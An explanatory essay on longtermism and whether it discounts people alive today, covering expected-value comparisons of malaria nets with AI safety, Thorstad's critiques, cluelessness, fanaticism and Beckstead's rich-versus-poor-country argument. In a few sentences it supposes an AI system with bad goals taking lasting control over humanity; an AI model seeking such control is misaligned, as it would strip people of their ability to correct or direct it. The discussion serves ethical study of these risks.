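# Longtermism and the charge that it discounts the lives of people alive today

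## What longtermism claims and what the charge against it is

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. The philosopher William MacAskill recalls in *'Longtermism'* (2019) that he proposed the word in October 2017, when the usual label was the clumsy "people interested in x-risk reduction". A research field has since grown up around the view, and Oxford University Press has published a collection on it, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). Longtermists think that the right action today may depend on its effects thousands or even millions of years from now, whereas people who urge a long view of climate change or poverty usually have decades in mind, perhaps a century.

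Many critics agree that the future matters. They object that once the calculation includes future people, those who are poor, sick or in danger today become a very small part of a very large total.

### The argument

In its simplest form the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Future people count as much as present people do.
2. There could be vastly many of them.
3. We can affect whether they exist and how well their lives go.
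4. Therefore, in many important choices, effects on the far future matter far more than effects on people alive today.

Premise 1 rests on temporal neutrality, the principle that a benefit or harm matters equally whenever it occurs. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) consider a choice between sparing one person from torture in ten years and sparing two people from the same torture in a hundred years, where nothing else depends on the choice. They think one should clearly save the two, and it is hard to disagree. Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, argues against strong forms of longtermism but supports this principle with another example. If the universe were going to freeze at midnight for a thousand years and then carry on without anyone noticing, nobody would have less reason today to buy a present for a birthday "tomorrow".

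The case for premise 2 is mostly multiplication. The Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, or ten million centuries. At ten billion people per century, that makes 100 million billion people. Greaves and colleagues give humanity only a 0.1% chance of lasting that long, which still leaves an expected 100 trillion future people, over 10,000 for each person now alive. (The expected number is the sum of each possible number multiplied by its probability.) In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) note that a 50% chance of no future people only halves the expected number, while a 1% chance of a much larger civilization can multiply it by a hundred. According to Thornley's *Summary* of their paper, their figure rises to at least a trillion trillion (10²⁴) when they allow for space settlement and conscious digital beings. Nobody has much evidence about those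 possibilities. The argument doesn't need them, but the smaller the expected number of future people, the more it depends on premise 3.

That premise is the easiest of the three to challenge, because nobody can foresee what most actions will lead to in a century's time. Longtermists answer by pointing to persistent states, which the world tends to stay in once it enters them. Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a ball on a golf green in a high wind, which rolls back and forth unpredictably but stays in the hole if it drops in. Human extinction is one such state, and the lasting rule of an AI system with bad goals might be another. This is why longtermists are interested in existential risks, meaning risks of extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

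Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book, doubts that anyone can deliberately shape the very distant future. The book's longest historical example is the abolition of slavery, which MacAskill thinks might never have happened without the early campaigners. Plant replies that if they brought abolition forward by 300 years, that would be a magnificent achievement but no evidence that people can steer events a million years away. This objection weakens the case for trying to improve values or institutions for the very long run. It does less damage to the case for preventing extinction, which is certain to be permanent if it happens.

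Plant also finds a gap between the premises and the conclusion. Philosophers matter, there could be many of them, and we can make their lives go better, yet nobody infers that helping philosophers is a key moral priority. To close the gap, longtermists need a comparison of sizes and a claim about duty. Riedener states the claim about duty as an extra premise: if we can expect to affect the existence and quality of billions of lives, our reasons to do so override nearly everything else, including promises, loyalty to friends and even the duty not to harm. This premise creates much of the conflict with ordinary morality. Riedener notes that MacAskill's book leaves it out and so reaches a weaker conclusion.

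### Stronger and weaker versions

Longtermism is the view that the far future is one key priority among others. Strong longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the far future are their most important feature, and Greaves and MacAskill distinguish two forms of it. Axiological strong longtermism is a claim about value, that far-future effects mostly determine which of our options is best. More exactly, in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and brings much larger benefits there than in the near future. The far future begins at some distant date, say a hundred years from now. Deontic strong longtermism is a claim about duty, that we ought to choose options that are near-best for the far future. Someone can accept the claim about value and reject the claim about duty, since doing less than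 the best is often permissible. Greaves and MacAskill try to connect the two by arguing that when the stakes are very high, we must choose the best option if it requires only a minor personal sacrifice and no serious moral constraint forbids it.

How far the view reaches into ordinary life is a separate matter. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, contrast two versions.

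| | Minimal longtermism | Expansive longtermism |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to improve the far future | Perhaps only direct work on existential risks from technology | A very wide variety of actions |
| Decisions it governs | Those of philanthropists, people choosing careers and some policymakers | Nearly all decisions by nearly everyone |
| Resources it could absorb | Perhaps less than 2% of world GDP | Possibly more than 50%, for decades |

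Greaves and Tarsney think the standard argument establishes only the minimal version of longtermism. The difference between this and a more demanding version is enormous for people now alive. Greaves and Tarsney observe that if longtermist reasoning implied that the world should spend 80% of its income on the far future, some would take this as proof that the reasoning had gone wrong. A shift of 2% would leave most spending on present people in place.

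None of these versions requires utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most total wellbeing. Utilitarians do reach strong longtermism quickly if they think the future is large and open to influence. But Barrett and Schmidt (2022) argue in *Longtermist political philosophy* that the standard case needs only a weighty duty to do good impartially, which may be one duty among several. MacAskill allows that someone who values all people equally may still save their own child before two strangers, or spend ten dollars at the movies when the money would do more good elsewhere. Greaves and MacAskill assume utilitarian values for simplicity, then test what happens without them. They call one assumption, temporal neutrality, "near-essential."

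Views about population raise a further problem for longtermism. On the total view, an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains, so adding happy lives is good and extinction would mean the loss of trillions of them. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan for this view favors making people happy but is neutral about making happy people. On this view, those who never come to exist lose nothing, so extinction is not much worse than the deaths it would involve. Plant uses this view to criticize the comparison between distance in time and distance in space, because a stranger on another continent exists whatever we do, whereas most far-future people are hypothetical.

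Greaves and MacAskill reply that some catastrophes would leave a huge population in existence. If an AI system took lasting control, people or other conscious beings might live under it for millions of years, and we could affect how well their lives went. This reply works on many person-affecting views but fails on the strictest ones, which do not allow ranking two futures that contain different people. Greaves and MacAskill dismiss those views as implausible for that reason.

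### Two meanings of "discount"

Both sides of the dispute accuse the other of discounting somebody, and they use the word differently.

Economists discount future benefits, and one reason for doing so is uncontroversial. We expect to be richer in the future, and an extra pound does less for a richer person. Longtermists accept this, but they object to pure time preference, which means valuing wellbeing less just because it comes later. MacAskill says that economists typically assume a rate of about 1.5% a year. At that rate, a life saved in a thousand years counts for about one three-millionth of a life saved today. Even a tiny rate has a huge effect over long periods. Riedener calculates that if each year's goods mattered 99.99% as much as those of the year before, our interests would count more than 10⁴³ times as much as those of people in a million years. Most moral philosophers reject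 pure time preference, but economists are more divided. In a survey of specialists that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38% favored a zero rate.

Critics who say that longtermists discount the living are objecting to what happens when lives are added up, since no longtermist in this debate gives a present person a lower weight. Suppose there are 8 billion people now and a million billion later, and each counts as one. A government can give every living person an extra year of healthy life, for a total of 8 billion years. Or it can fund a project that raises by one in 100,000 the chance that every later person gets the same extra year. The project has the larger expected gain, 10 billion years, although it will almost certainly make no difference to anyone. If the later people all live a thousand years from now, applying the 1.5% rate shrinks their 10 billion years to about 3,400, far below the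 8 billion for the living. Pure time preference would thus protect present people very well, but only by treating the suffering of later people as almost nothing.

A critic might look for a better reason to favor contemporaries, such as gratitude, friendship or kinship, but Riedener finds these too weak. They give us reason to care more about some people than about complete strangers, yet we should still care a good deal about strangers. Helping a quadrillion strangers alive today would outweigh almost anything, and so far nothing shows that future strangers deserve less. A critic who relies on relationships therefore has to explain why a huge number of future strangers would not outweigh them.

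### What the sum leaves out

Common-sense morality includes several commitments that do not seem to come from adding up benefits and harms. Most people think that someone who can easily rescue a drowning person must do so, even if the rescue ruins a suit and the money to replace it would have done more good elsewhere. They think justice requires repairing wrongs to the people who suffered them. They recognize special obligations, which are duties that arise from a relationship, such as being someone's parent, friend or fellow citizen. They also accept constraints, which are moral limits on harming or using people even when doing so would produce more good.

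An impartial total counts all this only as amounts of wellbeing, which is why it can look cold. Hyde (2023), in *The Problem with Longtermism*, recalls William Godwin's eighteenth-century example of a fire that threatens both an archbishop whose work benefits thousands and his chambermaid. Godwin thought the rescuer should save the archbishop, even if the chambermaid were the rescuer's own mother. Riedener's modern example is the United States' choice between aid to Ukraine and research on AI safety. On the strong longtermist view as he describes it, the 43 million Ukrainians are in themselves practically irrelevant to that decision. Their fate matters mainly through its effect on the distant future, or as a tie-breaker between options equally good in the long run.

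Several critics object that longtermism gives too little weight to people alive today. *Eigenism* (2026), which defends an ethics built on continuity between present and future selves, rejects the idea that the flourishing of living people is a mere "tie-breaker". *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, charges that longtermists let the sheer number of prospective people "drown out current moral problems". Hyde goes further and says that longtermists would sacrifice the whole present for a future that may never come, and that each later generation would owe the same sacrifice. That is a serious objection to a version of longtermism with no upper limit on what the present must give, but it doesn't apply to minimal longtermism, which might be satisfied with a fiftieth of world income.

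A moral argument is not wrong just because it seems cold. Singer (1972) made this point in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, written during a famine in East Bengal. Effective altruism, the movement within which longtermism developed, grew out of that essay and seeks to use evidence and reasoning to benefit others as much as possible. Singer argued that someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are insignificant beside a death. He held that it makes no moral difference whether the child is ten yards away or ten thousand miles away, so people in rich countries ought to give away much of what they spend on luxuries. He accepted that this upset "our traditional moral categories", but replied that how people actually judge has no bearing on whether the conclusion is valid. Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*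 credits the essay with inspiring the modern effective giving movement. Plant recounts that MacAskill, a leading effective altruist, at first took the same reasoning to mean focusing on the global poor, until others persuaded him of longtermism. MacAskill now extends the reasoning from distance in space to distance in time. Singer himself has become wary of where this leads, and warns in *The Hinge of History* (2021) that viewing today's problems mainly in terms of extinction can shrink them "to almost nothing".

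An argument first used to urge the rich to do more for the distant poor now supports spending on other things. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes the stakes as the importance of poverty, global health and climate change relative to more speculative threats. One question is whether longtermism can be reconciled with the welfare of people alive today. Plant suspects that in practice the priorities would not diverge much, since present people already have reason to prevent pandemics and wars. That needs checking against particular choices between helping identifiable people now and doing something that might help far more people later. Another question is how the effective altruism movement has handled the conflict, given that many people came to it through Singer's pond argument. The researcher Mollie Gleiberman argues that the movement told the public one thing and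 its committed members another.

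## Giving to malaria nets or to reducing far-future risk

Someone with $100 to give could buy insecticide-treated bednets for families in a malarial region, or fund work that very slightly reduces the chance of a catastrophe for all humanity. Greaves and MacAskill use this choice to test strong longtermism because they know of no well-evidenced way to do much more near-term good per dollar than buying nets. So if reducing far-future risk does far more good than buying nets, it probably does far more good than anything else we could do for people today.

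GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimates that malaria nets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Greaves and MacAskill treat this as an upper bound on the near-term good that $100 can do, though they concede that a more speculative project might do better. They leave out farm animals, to avoid comparing species, and any effects of nets on the distant future. They think nets are unlikely to also be the best way to help the far future.

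The comparison has changed over the years. In their 2019 working paper, Greaves and MacAskill considered a philanthropist with $10,000, assumed a quadrillion (10¹⁵) future people, and wrote that we can often "simply ignore" the first hundred or even thousand years of an action's effects. In the June 2021 version, they turned to a whole society deciding how to spend its money, replaced the single population figure with three, and limited the thesis to the most important decisions. A chapter with the same title appeared in a 2025 collection edited by Greaves and colleagues. Critics have tested the 2021 figures most closely.

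### The calculation

Greaves and MacAskill start by estimating how many people there might be in the future. Their restricted estimate is 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion, based on humanity staying on Earth for a million years with ten billion lives per century. Their low estimate is 10¹⁸. One way to reach it is to assign a one-in-a-billion chance to a civilization that fills the solar system and contains 10²⁷ lives, and no chance to anything larger. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, which allows for space settlement and digital minds.

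The most striking result is for AI safety, meaning research and policy work to keep advanced AI systems from doing what nobody intended.

1. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century, at least as bad as extinction, at 0.1%.
2. They estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of those catastrophes. One percent of 0.1% is 0.001%, or one in 100,000.
3. A gift of $100 is one ten-millionth of $1 billion. If it buys the same share of the reduction, it lowers the risk by one in a trillion (10⁻¹²).
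4. With 10²⁴ future lives at stake, the expected gain is 10²⁴ × 10⁻¹² = 10¹², or a trillion lives.

The same steps give a million lives on the low estimate and 100 on the restricted one. Step 3 assumes that a small gift does as much good per dollar as a large one. Greaves and MacAskill think this is roughly right and, if anything, too cautious, since donors usually fund the best opportunities first.

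Expected lives saved per $100:

| | Restricted (10¹⁴) | Low (10¹⁸) | Main (10²⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

The asteroid row has the firmest evidence. The chance that an asteroid at least 10 km across hits the Earth in the next century is about 1 in 150 million. Greaves and MacAskill assume that such an impact would have a 1% chance of killing everyone, and that advance warning would reduce that chance by a twentieth. Finding every remaining asteroid of this size, for at most $1.2 billion, would therefore cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 300 billion, a figure that Thornley also gives. NASA's earlier search was more cost-effective, because it found most of the dangerous objects for $71 million.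 Even on the restricted estimate, that search saved 0.05 expected lives per $100, twice as many as nets.

The pandemic calculation assumes a 1 in 22,000 risk of extinction over the century, and that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut that risk by 1%. On the restricted estimate, this spending does slightly less good per dollar than malaria nets.

AI safety is thus the only one of these options for new spending that beats nets on every estimate. If space settlement and digital minds are left out, the case depends on AI, and the AI figures have the least evidence behind them. The 0.1% is low compared with the median of about 5% in expert surveys from the time. But the claim that $1 billion would prevent 1% of catastrophes is a judgment, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence to guide it. When they wrote, the only major foundation focused on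 AI risk spent under $30 million a year on it, and they call this neglect crucial to the argument.

There is a lot of room for error, however. A billion dollars' worth of nets saves 250,000 lives. To match that with 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, the same money would have to cut existential risk by only 1 in 400 million. Greaves and MacAskill assume a cut 4,000 times as large.

### If later centuries stay dangerous

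To last a million years on Earth, humanity has to survive 10,000 centuries in a row. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that longtermists tend to forget this. Many of them think the risk of catastrophe this century is 15% or 20%. If the risk stays that high, humanity will not last long, whatever we do now.

Suppose that each century has ten billion lives and a 20% risk of extinction. Count a century only if humanity survives to the end of it. The chance of surviving this century is 80%, the chance of surviving this one and the next is 64%, and so on. These chances add up to four, so the expected number of centuries is four, or 40 billion lives. If we cut this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, and change nothing later, the expected number rises to 4.1, a gain of a billion lives. Removing this century's risk altogether would add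 only one expected century, because each later century would still have a 20% risk.

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* gives the general formula. If each century has value *v* and risk *r*, the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* adds *fv*. This gain doesn't depend on *r*, so halving a 20% risk is worth the same as halving a 2% risk. Subtracting a fixed amount *f* from the risk instead adds *fv*/*r*, which is smaller when *r* is higher. In this model, then, pessimists about extinction don't have more reason to work on preventing it, contrary to what people usually assume.

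Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI is a fixed amount, one in 100,000 for $1 billion. With ten billion lives per century, Thorstad's formula gives these results:

| Risk in every century | Expected lives per $100 for AI safety | Compared with nets |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05 | 2 times as many |
| 1% | 1 | 40 times as many |
| 0.1% | 10 | 400 times as many |

The estimate no longer includes the trillion lives. AI safety still saves more lives than nets for the same money, but at a 20% risk the margin is so small that a modest error in any input would reverse the result. However, someone who believes in a 20% risk probably attributes much of it to AI. If AI accounts for half, preventing 1% of AI catastrophes cuts the total risk by 0.1 percentage points, and $100 spent on AI safety saves about 5 lives, 200 times as many as the same amount spent on nets.

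Pandemic preparedness does much worse. Thorstad reworks the study from which Greaves and MacAskill took their pandemic figures. Under the two methods they relied on, the estimated cost of saving a year of life ranged from $18 to $1,600. When Thorstad counts only benefits in this century and adds a 20% risk in every century, the range becomes $35,000 to $3.1 million. With a 1% risk, the cost is still at least $1,800, while the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

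He finds a related mistake in a well-known calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom supposed that 10¹⁶ people could live over the next billion years, and concluded that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives. This works only if the cut applies to the total risk over all ten million centuries. If the risk per century is *r*, the total risk over *N* centuries is 1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million in every century. The seemingly tiny reduction would thus require near-perfect safety for longer than our species has existed, and people today have very little control over that safety.

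If existential risk is high, assuming that the future will get better strengthens the case for reducing that risk less than one might expect. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad lets the value of a century grow with the square of its distance from now. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5 times the value of the present century. If the risk is 0.2%, the same proportional cut is worth about 50,000 times that value. If every century is instead equally valuable and the risk is 20%, even cutting the risk by a tenth in every century, forever, is worth only five-ninths of a century.

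Longtermists can reply that the risk will fall because we live in an unusually dangerous period, after inventing technologies that could destroy us and before learning to control them. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose the 20% risk per century lasts for ten centuries and then drops to 0.01%. Surviving this century would then give us a 13% chance of reaching the safe period, which would last 10,000 centuries on average. With Greaves and MacAskill's one-in-100,000 cut in risk, $100 for AI safety would save about 13 lives, over 500 times as many as $100 for nets. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis has too little evidence behind it to support this conclusion.

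But a longtermist doesn't have to be confident that the risk will fall. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that you can avoid the conclusion only if you think there is essentially no chance of reducing the risk to almost nothing. Even a 1% chance that the safe period starts right after this century, with its 10¹⁴ lives, contributes a trillion expected lives, about 25 times as many as the constant 20% risk does. This alone would make AI safety 40 times as good as nets. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it "overconfident" to be nearly sure that humanity will, or won't, survive for a billion years. It adds that even a constant risk might be a tenth of the 0.1% a year that the economist Nicholas Stern assumed.

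This is a good reply, and I see no way for a critic to meet it without arguing that lasting safety is extremely unlikely.

But the case for AI safety now depends on a future that may be improbable, as well as on a small chance of making a difference.

Ten billion lives per century may also be too many. Birth rates have fallen below replacement in most rich countries and are falling elsewhere. Thorstad reports projections by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears that only about 30 billion more people will ever be born if current trends continue. Spending $1 billion to cut risk by one in 100,000 would then be worth 300,000 lives, almost the same as spending it on nets. Birth rates over many centuries are very hard to project, and Thorstad advises healthy doubt. Population also affects what else is worth doing. In *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and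 Eden (2025) argue that it is not under standard population models. On Thorstad's account of their work, a war or famine could reduce the number of future lives by between a hundredth and a tenth as much as extinction would. Preventing such disasters also helps people alive today.

### Effects that fade

In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill thought the most serious objection to strong longtermism was that the effects of our actions might "wash out", or shrink so quickly that the near-term effects matter most. They replied that some states, such as extinction, persist. The philosopher Christian Tarsney has built a model of how persistent an effect must be to overcome this objection. Thorstad sets out this model and then modifies it.

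Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. One provides 10,000 years of healthy life for certain, about what good global health programs achieve. The other raises by a small amount *p* the probability that humanity survives the next thousand years. Humanity then spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, and every year there is a probability *r* that some event wipes out the difference we made. The expected value of the longtermist option is

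*p* ∫ (*vₑ* + *vₛ* *n*(*st*)) e^(−*rt*) d*t*,

where *vₑ* is the value of life on Earth per unit of time, *vₛ* is the value of life around each settled star, and *n*(*st*) is the number of stars within reach after time *t* at speed *s*. The last factor, e^(−*rt*), is the chance that the difference has lasted until then. It shrinks steadily, while the number of settled stars grows with roughly the cube of time, so the result is very sensitive to *r*.

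Tarsney finds that the longtermist option is better if *r* is below 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3% per century. Thorstad thinks settlers would stop to fill each new planet before moving on. If they spend a thousand years on each planet and then travel five light-years, the threshold falls to about 0.15% per century. Both figures are far below the 15% to 20% that many longtermists give for the present century, so longtermists again need the future to be much safer, or at least to have a reasonable chance of being so.

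*Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research organization Forethought, argues that events other than extinction can have effects on astronomical timescales, because the coming century might lock in particular values, institutions and distributions of power. This would give longtermists more to work on, but they would still need *r* to be low, since an institution has to survive every later upheaval to keep its effect.

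### Not knowing what will help

If we cannot tell whether an effect will be good or bad, it cannot help us choose what to do, even if it lasts for a million years. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. Its simplest form is harmless because the unknown effects cancel out in expectation. For example, going shopping today may change who meets whom, and so who is alive centuries from now, but we have no reason to expect those people to be better or worse for the world than the people who would have lived otherwise.

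Greaves and MacAskill argue that AI safety is different because we know what it is meant to do. They say it would be too pessimistic to think it no more likely to succeed than to backfire. This may be true, but small differences in those chances matter a great deal. Suppose the spending has a 51% chance of helping as much as they assume and a 49% chance of doing equal harm, perhaps by giving companies the confidence to release dangerous systems sooner. On the restricted estimate, $100 still saves 2 expected lives, 80 times as many as nets. If we swap the percentages, it loses 2 expected lives. It is hard to believe that anyone can estimate those chances to within two percentage points.

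Some philosophers think that with evidence this poor we should use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. If some probabilities in the range favor nets and others favor AI safety, then neither is definitely better. Greaves and MacAskill reply that no reasonable range includes probabilities that favor nets. They say that to favor nets, one might have to believe that there will be only 10¹⁴ future people, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and that $1 billion would prevent only 0.001% of such catastrophes. On those assumptions, AI safety work would save 0.001 lives per $100. They find that combination unreasonable, and it does look extreme. But their example varies only the size of the benefit, and the harder question is whether AI safety work helps at all.

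Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would probably have overlooked the benefits of science and might have tried to spread Christianity by force. We too are probably missing something important. Greaves and MacAskill answer that a rational person can allow for this by including a catch-all possibility, "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of", and still choose the option that looks best on present evidence. But the catch-all needs a value, and if we have no idea whether the things we have overlooked count for or against AI safety, any value we choose will be arbitrary.

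They also suggest that a society unsure what to do could pay for research or invest its money until it knows more. In 1790 Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, and after two hundred years Boston's fund had grown to almost $5 million and Philadelphia's to $2.3 million, so money can last for a couple of centuries. But investing it for later helps only if the people who eventually spend it can foresee the far future better than we can.

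Another worry is that the odds of reducing far-future risk are poorly known. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, and giving to nets is more like betting on the first urn. Greaves and MacAskill regard this preference as irrational. They add that an altruist should care more about how uncertain the world's prospects are than about how uncertain their own contribution is. The risk of extinction is already very uncertain, and preparing for pandemics need not make it more uncertain.

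Cluelessness does not straightforwardly favor nets either, because saving a child's life also has unforeseeable effects that go on for centuries, through the child's descendants and the local economy. A donor who cares equally about all consequences is therefore as clueless about nets as about AI safety. To prefer nets, the donor has to decide that unforeseeable effects should not guide the choice, and can then base it on the lives that nets save this decade.

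### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

The figure of a trillion lives saved for $100 is an expected value. The donation has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing a catastrophe, so it will almost certainly achieve nothing. A theory that tells us to give up a sure benefit for a tiny enough chance of an enormous one is called fanatical.

Greaves and MacAskill give the example of choosing between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million people in expectation, a thousand times as many, but taking it almost certainly means that the thousand die and no one is saved. Most people think it is at least permissible to save the thousand. Greaves and MacAskill call this one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

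Their main defense is that avoiding fanaticism has consequences that are hard to accept, as Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown. If you were certain to save a thousand people, you could trade that for a 99.9% chance of saving ten thousand, which seems an obvious improvement. Each further trade lowers the probability by a thousandth of itself and multiplies the number saved by ten. After about 27,600 trades, you have a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving an unimaginable number of people. To avoid ending up there, you must refuse some trade, and so hold that no increase in the number saved, however large, could make up for a very slight fall in probability, which is also hard to defend. The argument shows that every option has an unwelcome consequence, which is weaker than showing that we should be fanatical.

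Greaves and MacAskill also argue that the probabilities are not all that small. People wear seat belts and cycle helmets to avoid risks of about one in a million, and this isn't considered fanatical. On their figures, a society that spends $1 billion on AI safety has a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, while an individual who gives $10,000 has a one-in-ten-billion chance. (The paper prints $10 billion in place of $1 billion at this step, which would make the individual's chance one in 100 billion.) They accept that the objection has more force for individuals, but they trust our judgment about what society should do more than our intuitions about very small probabilities. A donor might also think of their gift as one of many thousands that together make up the $1 billion.

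The seat-belt comparison covers the chance that the money makes a difference, but the chance that the future is large enough also matters. On the restricted estimate, which doesn't depend on space settlement, $1 billion spent on AI safety saves 4,000 times as many expected lives as the same amount spent on nets. With Thorstad's 20% risk and a 1% chance of lasting safety, most of that benefit comes from a one-in-ten-million chance, which is small but not absurd. Asteroid detection and pandemic preparedness beat nets only on the larger estimates. If the low estimate comes from a one-in-a-billion chance of filling the solar system, then $250 billion spent on pandemic preparedness has about a one-in-two-quadrillion chance of producing the benefit that justifies it. Someone who refuses to act on such odds should fund nets ahead of asteroid detection and pandemic preparedness, but could still put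 AI safety first.

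## Saving lives in rich countries or in poor ones

Greaves and MacAskill count a life saved by a malaria net as one life and leave out its effects on the distant future. Including those effects can change which lives it seems most important to save. In his doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) suggests that saving a life in a rich country may do substantially more good than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. The suggestion takes up one paragraph in nearly 200 pages, but critics quote it as a sign of what longtermism implies.

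### The reasoning

Beckstead starts with someone who cures a child's blindness. Most people think the main benefit is that the child has a better life. But the child may also earn more as an adult, the parents have more free time, and the school spends less on teaching the child. These changes affect other people, who affect others in turn. Beckstead calls these "ripple effects" and thinks they may far outweigh the benefit to the child if they go on for long enough.

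Economic growth is one way the effects of saving a life could last. Many economies have grown steadily for two hundred years, and a slightly larger economy today may mean a much larger one later. If an extra $100 of output compounds at 2% a year, it becomes about $720 after a century and $5,200 after two.

The argument about rich and poor countries then runs as follows.

1. Saving a life has side effects on other people, some of which last for generations.
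2. Rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more, so saving a life there may have larger side effects.
3. Over the very long run, side effects may matter more than the benefit to the person saved.
4. So saving a life in a rich country may be substantially more important, other things being equal.

Beckstead qualifies this heavily. He writes that the conclusion "now seems more plausible to me", and that by ordinary humanitarian standards the two lives are about equally important, provided the benefits to them are roughly comparable. He uses "important" to mean only having good consequences for the world, and sets aside questions of justice, special obligations and how much the present generation should sacrifice. The paragraph illustrates what might follow if the best ways to shape the far future are broad ones, such as better education, rather than targeted ones, such as deflecting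 asteroids. He adds that nobody knows how large or how good the side effects of ordinary good works are, and he doesn't investigate this at length. He also allows that altruists might do better in practice by aiming at predictable benefits to people alive today, much as a trader may earn more by following simple rules than by calculating the return on every trade.

The argument works only if the side effects are good as well as large, and Beckstead's own example shows how uncertain this is. He supposes that over the next century there is a 1% chance of war between major nuclear powers, a 1% chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1% chance that this kills everyone. If the world developed a year faster and this cut the chance of war from 1% to 0.99%, the risk of extinction would fall by one in 100 million. Since he puts humanity's expected future at ten billion years or more,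 that is worth 100 expected years of civilization. But he accepts that someone else's calculation could show a loss of 100 years instead.

Faster innovation could do harm by bringing dangerous technologies sooner. Longtermists generally think that the greatest risks come from new technology, especially AI and engineered pathogens. If they are right, and innovation increases those risks, the fact that rich countries innovate more could be a reason to save lives in poor countries instead.

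### The difference in cost

Effective altruists usually recommend saving lives in poor countries because it costs much less. *Why Not Effective Altruism?* (Chappell 2023), a defense of the movement's principles, puts the cost of saving a child's life through GiveWell's top charities at about $5,000, close to the figure for nets. If saving a life in a rich country cost $1 million, the same money would save about 200 children in poor countries.

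To see what would overturn this, measure side effects in lives. Let *R* be the side effects of saving one life in the rich country and *P* those of saving one life in the poor country. Spending the money in the rich country does more good only if

1 + *R* > 200(1 + *P*), or *R* > 199 + 200*P*.

| Side effects per life saved in the poor country (*P*) | Side effects needed per life saved in the rich country (*R*) |
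|---|---|
| 0 | more than 199 lives |
| 1 life | more than 399 lives |
| 10 lives | more than 2,199 lives |
| 1,000 lives | more than 200,199 lives |

So if side effects are good in both places, even enormous ones would make money do more good in the rich country only if they were more than 200 times as large there. If they rose in proportion to income, they would be fifty times as large in a country with fifty times the income per person, and the money would still do at least four times as much good in the poor country.

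Income may also be a poor guide to side effects. Chappell mentions that a small core of educated citizens might greatly improve a country's prospects. If so, educating one more child might matter most where few people have any schooling. Singer similarly argues that if this is a decisive moment in history, helping people escape poverty and get an education is as likely as almost anything else to improve the long-run course of history.

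The result depends on the difference in cost. If a neglected treatment saved lives in the rich country for $50,000 each, only ten times the cost in the poor country, a fifty-fold difference in side effects could reverse the result. Saving lives in the rich country would do more good once each life saved in the poor country had side effects worth about a quarter of a life.

This explains how Beckstead, who was then giving part of his graduate stipend to fight global poverty, could also write the paragraph. But costs are sometimes equal. If a hospital network has one spare course of a drug that would save one patient in either country at the same cost, *R* only has to be larger than *P* to favor the rich country, and someone who accepts Beckstead's reasoning should send the drug there.

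### Worth and consequences

In Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), the philosopher Émile Torres, who also argues that longtermism could excuse atrocities, takes Beckstead's paragraph to mean that "we should actually care more about people in rich countries". Torres points to the history of colonialism and exploitation that helped make many countries poor, and suggests that longtermism supports white supremacy in the sense used by the legal scholar Frances Lee Ansley, meaning a system in which white people hold most of the power and resources, whatever anyone's private attitudes.

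The word "care" changes the claim, because Beckstead compares the effects of saving each life and doesn't give the person in the poor country a lower moral status. Doctors who vaccinate nurses first in an epidemic do so because they expect healthy nurses to save other people, not because they think nurses are worth more than their patients. In a note added later to the dissertation, Beckstead denied that lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable and said that public health work should generally put worse-off countries first.

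Torres also attributes Beckstead's view to Hilary Greaves, but on weaker evidence. In the interview Torres quotes, Greaves says there is a clear place for transferring resources to the global poor, but that longtermism suggests "something else may be better still". Someone could believe that preventing pandemics is better still without ranking lives in rich countries above lives in poor ones.

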